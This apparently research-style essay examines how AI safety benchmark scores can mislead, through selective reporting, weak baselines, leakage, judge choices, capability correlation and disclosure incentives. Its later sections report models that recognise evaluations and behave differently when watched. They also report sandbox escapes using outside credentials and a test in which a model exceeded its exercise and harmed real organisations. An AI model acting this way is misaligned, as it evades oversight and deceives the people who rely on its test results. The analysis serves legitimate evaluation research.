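When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The version people could download was different. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested model to appeal to human voters (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

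Meta had partly disclosed the customised version by putting "Experimental" in its name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. But Yann LeCun went further than LMArena had. As he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as an admission of manipulation. It is one departing employee's account, though it fits what outsiders had already found about Maverick.

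The score of 1417 may have been accurate for the model tested, but customers couldn't get that model. A developer could mislead people about safety in the same way by testing a model with safeguards that some of its customers won't have. Anthropic's published self-harm results for Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the instructions used on its consumer site, show how much such safeguards can change the results.

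### The most flattering benchmark

A developer with only one model can choose among tests instead. Suppose its new model is no safer than the old one, and it compares them on twenty benchmarks. On each, there is a 5% chance that luck alone will produce what looks like an improvement. The chance of at least one false improvement is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%, and the average number is one. If the developer features that benchmark and leaves out the other nineteen, readers can't distinguish the result from real progress.

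This calculation assumes that luck on one benchmark is unrelated to luck on the others. If all twenty always rose and fell together, the chance of a false improvement would be only 5%. Real safety benchmarks probably fall between these extremes, since some share questions or use the same model to grade answers.

Developers can choose which benchmarks to report. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) compared three families of models and found that the reported benchmarks often differed between families and could change from one version to the next within a family.

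If developers chose flattering benchmarks on a large scale, their models should look stronger on the tests they care about than on other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's capability, made a related comparison between estimates based on nine benchmarks that AI companies had "optimized for" and estimates based on ten that they hadn't. Across repeated versions of the comparison, the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so chance alone could quite easily have produced differences this large. The result counts against a very large bias, but a comparison of so few benchmarks could have missed a moderate one.

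### Weak baselines

A model's score usually means little without a baseline to compare it with, and a developer can look good by choosing a weak one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined this in their own field, physics. They searched for every article that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a conventional method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster and only four that it was slower.

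They judged that 60 of the 76 winning articles (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a quick, rough answer from machine learning with a slow, very accurate one from a conventional program. This is unfair because the conventional program can also run faster at lower accuracy. Others picked an inefficient conventional method when much better ones existed.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and machine learning did worse than the conventional method in seven. The most cited article had reported a program up to 1,000 times faster than the conventional method, but against the stronger baseline it was about seven times faster. The program in the second most cited article went from 24 times faster to ten times slower. They also noticed that articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, which is a reason to be more suspicious of large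 ones.

The study also looked for signs of reporting bias. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. The study also compared the 76 winning articles with 60 articles about physics-informed neural networks, a different technique that specialists know to be slower than conventional methods. Relative speed was mentioned in 80% of abstracts in the winning group, but in only 8% of those about the slower technique.

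That contrast is less striking than it seems, because an article could enter the winning group only if it compared speeds somewhere. Seven articles on the slower technique also compared speeds, and five of them (71%) mentioned speed in the abstract, which is not far below 80%. The better evidence is that the other 53 articles didn't report relative speed at all, although their authors presumably knew it was a weakness. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

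A broader study, *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), found no sign of one related bias in 1,122 cases where scientists had tried AI as a replacement for an existing method. Articles were about equally likely to give figures for computing cost whether or not the AI method had performed better (p = 0.81). But this test covers only published cases and one kind of omission, so it can't show how many failed attempts scientists left unpublished.

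A baseline can also be weak because researchers spent little effort adjusting its settings, which is done by trial and error. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) found that the number of tries can determine which model performs better. In one experiment, they compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network at judging the sentiment of a text. The simple method did better on average with fewer than ten tries each, but the neural network did better with more. A researcher who prefers the simple method can therefore get a favourable result by stopping early.

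Their remedy is to publish the best score a reader should expect for each number of tries. It rests on a short formula. If a single try has probability $P(V \le v)$ of scoring no higher than $v$, then the probability that the best of $n$ independent tries scores no higher than $v$ is

$$P(V \le v)^n$$

If 90% of single tries score 80 or less, there is only a 35% chance that the best of ten tries will score 80 or less. The team also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language technology, and none reported all the details the team recommends reporting.

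Many AI developers don't test their rivals' models themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that developers had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports in 22 of them, and had rerun every model under the same conditions in only eight. Scores for the same model can vary a lot between sources. *Rufus-Air* (2026) notes that GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 on a benchmark called Multi-challenge in a report by Nvidia, but 45.34 on the leaderboard of the benchmark's owner. A developer whose own model scored 52 could make it look better than GPT-OSS-120B by copying the lower score.

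### Mistakes that look like success

Some results are too good because of data leakage, an error in which information about the test answers gets into a model's training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields, from radiology to computer security. They also reran studies that predict civil wars. Every paper they checked that claimed complex machine learning models were superior to logistic regression, a decades-old method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

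Selective reporting makes leakage more harmful, though publishing every result wouldn't prevent it. If ten teams work on a problem and one accidentally leaks the test answers to its model, that team will probably get the highest score, and everyone else will hear about its result first. Readers are unlikely to notice the leak, since Kapoor and Narayanan say none of the errors in the civil war studies were visible from the papers alone.

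### Prompts and judges

There is direct evidence that scoring settings affect safety results. Safety tests often use a second model, called a judge, which follows written instructions to decide whether each answer is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of those instructions, using one judge to score answers from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For four of the six models, the share varied by more than 13 percentage points.

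Changing the wording of the instructions but not their structure shifted a model's result by 10.8 points on average, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 versions. A developer could therefore try several reasonable versions, keep the one that gave the lowest figure and defend it as a normal way to score the test.

Some safety measures are harder to manipulate by choosing a favourable judge. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how far different judges agree. Their results had a correlation of 0.990, almost perfect agreement, on whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The correlation was only 0.356 on whether it had complied with a harmful request. The judges disagreed mainly about borderline answers, such as a warning followed by indirect help. Neither study shows that developers choose judges for their leniency, but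 the choice of judge most affects the measure of compliance with harmful requests, which matters most for misuse.

### Do these findings apply to safety scores?

The studies of private variants, weak baselines, tuning and leakage all concern capability or predictive performance. Their findings about selection apply to safety benchmarks only if a developer has several safety results and sees them before deciding what to publish. The developer must also want the published score to look good, and luck or judgement must be able to change the test result.

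Singh and colleagues describe choosing among several final candidate models as a very common part of building a language model. However, choosing the one with the best coding score may not inflate the developer's safety score. If luck on the coding test is unrelated to luck on the safety test, the chosen model's safety score is no more likely to be too high than any other candidate's.

Whether a high or low score looks good for the developer also depends on the test. A developer wants a high score for refusing harmful requests. On a test of whether the model could help to build a weapon, a low score makes release easier, so the developer may be tempted not to try hard to draw out the ability. Academics who invent jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, because an attack that works makes a better paper. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that neither academic attack papers nor developers' safety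 reports are an unbiased census. Combining the two wouldn't necessarily cancel out the biases, since nobody knows how large either one is.

Selective reporting can remove every visible failure from a safety result, even when scores have only a few percentage points left to rise. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe variants of a model, each of which refuses 99% of harmful requests. The chance that a given variant refuses all 200 test prompts is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 76%. The developer could then publish a perfect score for a model that fails on one in every hundred harmful requests. If millions of people used the model, this would add up to many failures.

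No one appears to have directly estimated reporting bias in safety scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests on chemical and biological weapons, mentions selective testing and disclosure as a known problem and says similar concerns might arise over safety in future. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively but doesn't measure how often they do.

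*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to check at least 30 alignment papers for five good practices, starting with a pilot of ten. This will show only what the papers contain. To estimate how much selective reporting inflates safety scores, someone outside a company would need to see all of its safety results, including those for abandoned variants and tests, and compare them with the system card. Until someone does this, there is no basis for assuming either that safety scores are about right or that they are a third too high, as the published benefits of antidepressants were.

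## When does a better safety score mean a safer model?

Suppose a developer's new model scores 85% on a truthfulness test where the old one scored 70%. The new model may be more honest. It may also have more factual knowledge, which would raise the score even if nobody had worked on honesty, or it may have detected that it was being tested. Readers can't tell which from the score alone, even if the developer publishes every safety result it has.

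Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how much of a safety score reflects general capability. They found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. The models they tested are now old, but the method works on any set of models.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

The team began with a table of scores for 26 chat models, such as Llama-3 70B, on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

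They then reduced the 12 columns to one capability score per model. To do this they used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main pattern in a table. If $B$ is the rescaled table, the first principal component, $PC_1$, is the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) The capability score of model $i$ is its weighted total:

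$$(B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the study, co-author adamk suspects a plain average of the benchmarks would have led to very similar findings.

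Finally, the team ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed any scale on which a lower number was safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between safety and capability. This measure uses only the order of the models. For $n$ models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Say five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are off by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical orders would give 100% and opposite orders −100%.

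As a check, the team repeated the last step with figures for the computing power used to train each model, where they could find or estimate them. The results were mostly similar.

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues used the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%. A safety benchmark with a correlation near that figure behaves much like another capability test. They call anything below 40% low.

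### Which benchmarks tracked capability?

The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative:

| Benchmark | What a safe model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as judged by another model | 78.7% |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Picks the answer that the text supports | 76.8% |
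| Chatbot Arena | Wins visitors' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes common in the United States | 28.5% |
| Jailbreaks (three sets) | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Answers "cannot be determined" | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
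| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

A negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe. For example, they were more likely to flatter users and knew more that could help an attacker. The WMDP result is almost true by definition, because WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, and capable models know more about most things.

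Scores on the two halves of BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated with general capabilities in opposite directions. In one half, the text contains the answer, so a model mainly needs to read well. BBQ includes those questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones in the other half. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the unambiguous half as a safety metric.

ETHICS and the sycophancy test differ in a similar way. A model can do well on ETHICS by knowing what people consider right, whereas the sycophancy test measures what it does when a user wants a particular answer. The paper suggests that tests of moral knowledge may generally track capability more than tests of conduct do, but warns against relying on that distinction without measurement.

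The finding that about half of the benchmarks tracked capability depends on which ones count as safety benchmarks. The study includes Chatbot Arena because some researchers treat pleasing users as a form of alignment. It also includes GPQA, the set of hard science questions, because its creators intended it for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Stanford HAI lists GPQA as a capability benchmark, and its 77.7% correlation with capability would surprise few readers. The results for individual benchmarks are more useful than the overall share.

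With only 26 models, the smaller correlations are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 33.2% for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%, and the 81.2% for TruthfulQA with one from about 62% to 91%. Several of the models belong to the same families and probably resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores clearly correlated with capability in these models, but it is much less certain that scores on the bias benchmarks didn't.

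### How capability gets into a safety metric

Calibration is a good example, because the mathematics shows exactly where capability enters. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. For questions with two possible answers, it has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]$$

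Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The first part is the calibration error. The second part shrinks as the model gets more questions right.

A model can have a better (lower) Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated. Suppose one model gets half its answers right and gives each answer 50% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A second model gets 95% right but gives each answer 85% confidence. Its confidence is ten points below its accuracy, yet its Brier score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575.

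Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. For the square root of its calibration part alone, the correlation was only 20.1%. A developer could therefore advertise better calibration when its model had only become more accurate. It could avoid this mistake by reporting the calibration error separately.

### Who deserves the credit?

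A benchmark with a high correlation can still measure something about safety. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is less likely to mislead a patient, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger training run. But the 81.2% correlation for TruthfulQA casts doubt on the claim that a developer's safety work produced the better score.

Ren and colleagues want researchers to spend their time on problems that more capable models won't solve by default. They argue that if truthfulness improves anyway as models grow, safety researchers can leave it to others and work on jailbreaks or sycophancy. A company that announces a higher TruthfulQA score as a safety achievement may be taking credit for an improvement that would have happened without its safety team.

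A commenter on the forum post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and that developers may have put more safety work into them, which could explain the high correlation between capability and safety scores. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link, depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, and may not persist in more capable models.

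The forum post goes further than this concession, describing the ideal as training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that each new model is safer by default. If researchers found such methods and every developer used them, the correlations would rise because safety research had succeeded.

A fairer way to assign credit is to apply a safety technique to a single model and compare its scores before and after. Ren and colleagues consider this but doubt the practice would last once a benchmark became popular and developers could easily improve their scores by raising capability. Outsiders could also compare a finished model with others of similar capability. If those models average 80% on a test and the new one scores 85%, capability explains 80 points of its score and the developer has to explain the other five.

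Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't show the slope, meaning how much the score rises as capability rises. The paper warns about benchmarks that combine a high correlation with a steep slope, but it reports mostly correlations. Suppose five models score 90.1%, 90.2%, 90.3%, 90.4% and 90.5%, in order of capability. The correlation is 100%, but no company could advertise a gain of 0.4 points as a breakthrough, and a safety technique that raised one model to 97% would clearly stand out.

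adamk accepted the point. A benchmark with little spread in its scores may be hard to use for safetywashing despite a high correlation, and adamk wrote that the paper could have said so explicitly. adamk added that this holds usually but not always, and that scores can be close together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. For example, a test may be so hard that every model fails it.

A low correlation with capability doesn't validate a safety benchmark, as Ren and colleagues make clear. Random scores would also have a correlation of about zero with capability.

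### Do the old correlations still hold?

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and at least one pattern looks out of date. The more capable models did slightly worse on BBQ's ambiguous questions, though with 26 models this could have been chance. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as its most capable model in September 2026, answered 100% of them correctly.

adamk and colleagues expected changes of this kind. They noted that TruthfulQA had tracked capability less closely among weaker models, and thought it reasonable to predict that sycophancy would follow the same path. Some of Anthropic's results fit that prediction. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and better on most alignment measures. It also found that its more capable Opus and Mythos models were better aligned than Sonnet 5.

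Other results fit less well. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with the older Mythos 5 on its standard tests of harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias. These comparisons cover a few models from one company, which trains them for safety and capability at the same time, so they can't replace a new version of the 2024 study. But they suggest that the old figures may not apply to a model released this year.

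Capability and dangerous knowledge still seem to be linked. In the same card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it added safeguards that block such requests in the version on general sale. For this kind of risk, buyers and regulators need to know how well the safeguards work, because more capable models will probably score worse on tests like WMDP.

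### Fewer failures, but worse ones

A model can become more dangerous even as its safety scores truly improve. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. The model also beat its predecessors on nearly every safety and alignment measure. Yet the card described it as posing the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

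Simple arithmetic shows how both statements can be true. The total harm from a model is roughly

$$\text{number of tasks} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{average harm per failure}$$

A fall in the failure rate from 25% to 0.8% is a reduction by a factor of about 31. Suppose people then give the better model four times as many tasks, and each failure does ten times as much damage because the model has access to more important systems. Total harm is multiplied by 40 and divided by 31, so it rises by more than a quarter.

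These multipliers are invented, and in many uses the lower failure rate will matter most. But a safety benchmark usually measures only the failure rate. The number of tasks and the harm per failure are both likely to grow with capability, and they also depend on who uses the model and what they connect it to. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that progress on properties such as truthfulness doesn't mean that overall risk has fallen.

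### Ordinary users and attackers

Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to make the model fail. The favourable AILuminate ratings, for example, may be accurate for ordinary use, but they don't apply to jailbreaks. A model that is safer in ordinary use may even be less safe against jailbreaks. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary requests and 40% of jailbreaks, while the figures for model B are 3% and 10%. A company that wants a writing assistant for its own staff might sensibly choose A. Someone worried about criminals should prefer B, because a person who wants help with a crime is likely to keep trying after the first refusal.

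Readers can miss this difference when benchmarks share the label "robustness". Ren and colleagues tested several benchmarks that are all presented as measures of how well a model withstands hostile input. The older ones use typos, paraphrases and trick questions, and two of these had correlations with capability of 65.5% and 81.5%. All three sets of jailbreaks had negative correlations with capability. A developer could therefore report a real gain on the older tests for a model that is no harder to jailbreak than the previous one.

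The reason more capable models did worse against jailbreaks is unclear. They may have been easier to fool, or weaker models may have agreed to harmful requests just as often but lacked the ability to carry them out. If the second explanation is right, the weaker models were safe only because they couldn't do the task well.

Attackers also keep inventing new methods, so attack test results go out of date sooner than most other test results. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That is reassuring about the methods people had tried by then, but less so about later ones.

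### Models that recognise a test

All these tests depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. It may not do so if it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in testing and behave differently once customers use it.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, illustrates the problem. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos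 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the improvement appeared in controlled tests.

That qualification matters because Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. It expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also examined an early version. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, that version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

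A score of 3.1% might rule out very little, as an extreme case shows. If a model recognised 96% of tests and always behaved well in them, but broke the rules in 78% of the remaining 4%, its overall score would be about 3.1%. A model that broke the rules 3.1% of the time, whether or not it believed it was being tested, would get the same score but be far safer to use.

This isn't an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. It would also help to know how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If it suspects a test nearly all the time then too, the suspicion gives it little reason to behave differently in tests, and the test results should predict its ordinary behavior fairly well.

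Experiments provide evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

The size of any such effect is unclear for Mythos 5.2. According to the system card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that this awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation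 awareness*, cheema (2026) examines these figures and objects that the card contains little or no estimate of how the model's choices changed, or whether they got better or worse.

Even so, the sandbox result probably reflects some real improvement. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 too, but that model still broke the sandbox rules in 39% of scenarios. If awareness explained the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have to respond to it very differently from Mythos 5, which is possible but would need explaining. Opus 5.5 also did about as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, with a lower rate of awareness in the transcripts.

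XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

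Testers can't tell how often a model recognizes a test by counting how often it says so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Someone who relied on the models' statements would have concluded that awareness was becoming less common. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

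Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less dependable in general. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

A more direct approach is to suppress the model's internal signs of awareness of being tested and rerun the same scenarios. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have enough access to do this, and says that testers did it with Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5.2 still broke the rules in about 3% of scenarios, the improvement would look real. If the figure rose to 30%, most of the improvement would have depended on the model's awareness of being tested. However, interfering with a model's internal activity may also change its behaviour for other reasons.

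Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's favourable alignment results from a month earlier poorly predicted this behaviour. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

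AISI later recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out what had gone wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

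They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise, a developer might dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model had identified the situation as harmless. In July, Mythos 5's reasoning described a situation involving real people as simulated.

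## What incentives does a published safety score create?

Economists have long studied markets in which sellers know more than buyers about a product's quality, and many of their models can be applied to AI developers. In the optimistic models, published scores let customers pay for safety, and even developers with poor scores have to publish them. In others, a developer hides a bad score, neglects whatever the score leaves out, or publishes a warning that makes a rival speed up. The models show what would happen under certain assumptions, not how AI developers behave in practice.

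### When buyers can pay for safety

A bank might have to choose between two customer service assistants that cost the same and work equally well. One reveals a customer's private details in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the other in 1 of every 100. If the bank expects 10,000 conversations a month and each leak costs it about $1,000, the safer assistant would cause 10 leaks a month instead of 100, saving the bank about $90,000. If both developers publish reliable leak rates, the developer of the safer assistant can charge up to about $90,000 a month more, which gives its rival a good reason to catch up.

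Without those rates, the bank can't tell the assistants apart and will pay the same for either. The safer developer earns no return on the money it spends to prevent leaks, so it may stop spending it. Economists call this the lemons problem, after a slang term for bad used cars.

Published safety scores give developers a commercial incentive to reduce only the harms that buyers care about. A bank loses money if a model leaks its customers' data, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that leaks less. If a criminal uses the same model to write fraudulent emails to strangers, the losses fall on the strangers, and the bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses such requests. Competition for customers should therefore do more to reduce leaks than to prevent misuse, even if developers report both equally well.

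### Why silence might be bad news

A developer may not benefit from withholding a poor safety score. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with the example of a seller offering a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller is allowed to say nothing but not to lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller does best by stating the true number, even without competitors.

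Suppose the true safety of models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay one dollar for each point of safety they expect. If no developer publishes a score, customers assume 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would earn more by publishing. Once those developers publish, the remaining models average 25, so developers with scores above 25 would also earn more by publishing. The average then falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer whose model scores 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling.

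Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which to show a buyer. If showing the data is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that missing data is very unfavourable, so the salesman shows everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

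Buyers may not be able to tell when an AI developer withholds results, since readers of a system card often don't know which tests the developer ran. Someone who sees seven good bias results can't be suspicious about three missing ones without knowing they exist. A missing result is much easier to notice on a well-known shared benchmark.

Unravelling also requires claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A public benchmark score resembles the diamond's weight if outsiders can rerun the test, while a score from a developer's internal simulation is more like the boast, even if it is reported precisely.

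Grossman concluded that laws forcing sellers to disclose information add nothing to laws against lying if disclosure is free, claims are easy to verify and buyers are sceptical enough. If any of those conditions fails, some AI developers will not disclose their safety scores.

### How many developers would stay silent?

Publishing a score takes staff time and may reveal secrets. Say this costs a developer as much as losing 10 points of safety in customers' eyes. Let $t$ be the score at which publishing and staying silent are equally profitable. Every model below $t$ stays silent, so the silent models average $t/2$, and customers pay that much for them. A developer exactly at the threshold earns $t - 10$ by publishing, so

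$$t - 10 = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad t = 20$$

Developers whose models score below 20 don't publish. For example, a developer with a score of 18 would earn 8 by publishing but earns 10 by not publishing. Customers value models without published scores at 10, which is correct on average, but they can't tell a model that scores 2 from one that scores 18.

Now let publishing be free, but let half the customers take silence to mean average quality, which is 50. The other half reason correctly and pay $t/2$. If a developer sells equally to both groups, the threshold is where

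$$t = \frac{1}{2} \times 50 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{t}{2} = 25 + \frac{t}{4}, \qquad t \approx 33$$

A third of developers now withhold their scores. Their models score about 17 on average, so the credulous customers overestimate them by 33 points. If publishing also carried a penalty equivalent to 10 points, the minimum score at which developers publish would rise to about 47.

Some silence can survive even when publishing is free and every customer is sceptical. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a developer may never have run the test. Take 200 developers, of whom 100 have no score and have models that average 50. Among the other 100, those below $t$ stay silent. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average for all the silent models:

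$$t = \frac{100 \times 50 + t \times \frac{t}{2}}{100 + t}, \qquad t \approx 41$$

A developer that scores 35 can withhold the result and be mistaken for one that never tested. If untested developers said they had not tested, and customers could check, withholding a low score would no longer conceal it and the unravelling would start again. Reuel and colleagues looked for such statements in release documents and found none.

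The exact thresholds depend on the even spread of scores and on the invented costs and shares.

### Are readers sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. In their game, a sender had private information and could choose whether to disclose it, and a receiver acted on whatever was disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

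The result resembles the calculation with credulous customers, in which developers withhold scores because they correctly expect some people to overrate them. But it doesn't show what share of AI customers are credulous. A bank with its own security team may be more suspicious than a participant in an experiment, and a reviewer who reads system cards closely can point out missing results to everyone else.

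However, AI customers rarely get the feedback they would need to become sceptical of missing scores. A company that buys a model with no published jailbreak results usually never learns what the score was. If an attack occurs a year later, the company won't know whether the developer knew about the weakness and didn't disclose it.

### Moving effort to what the score measures

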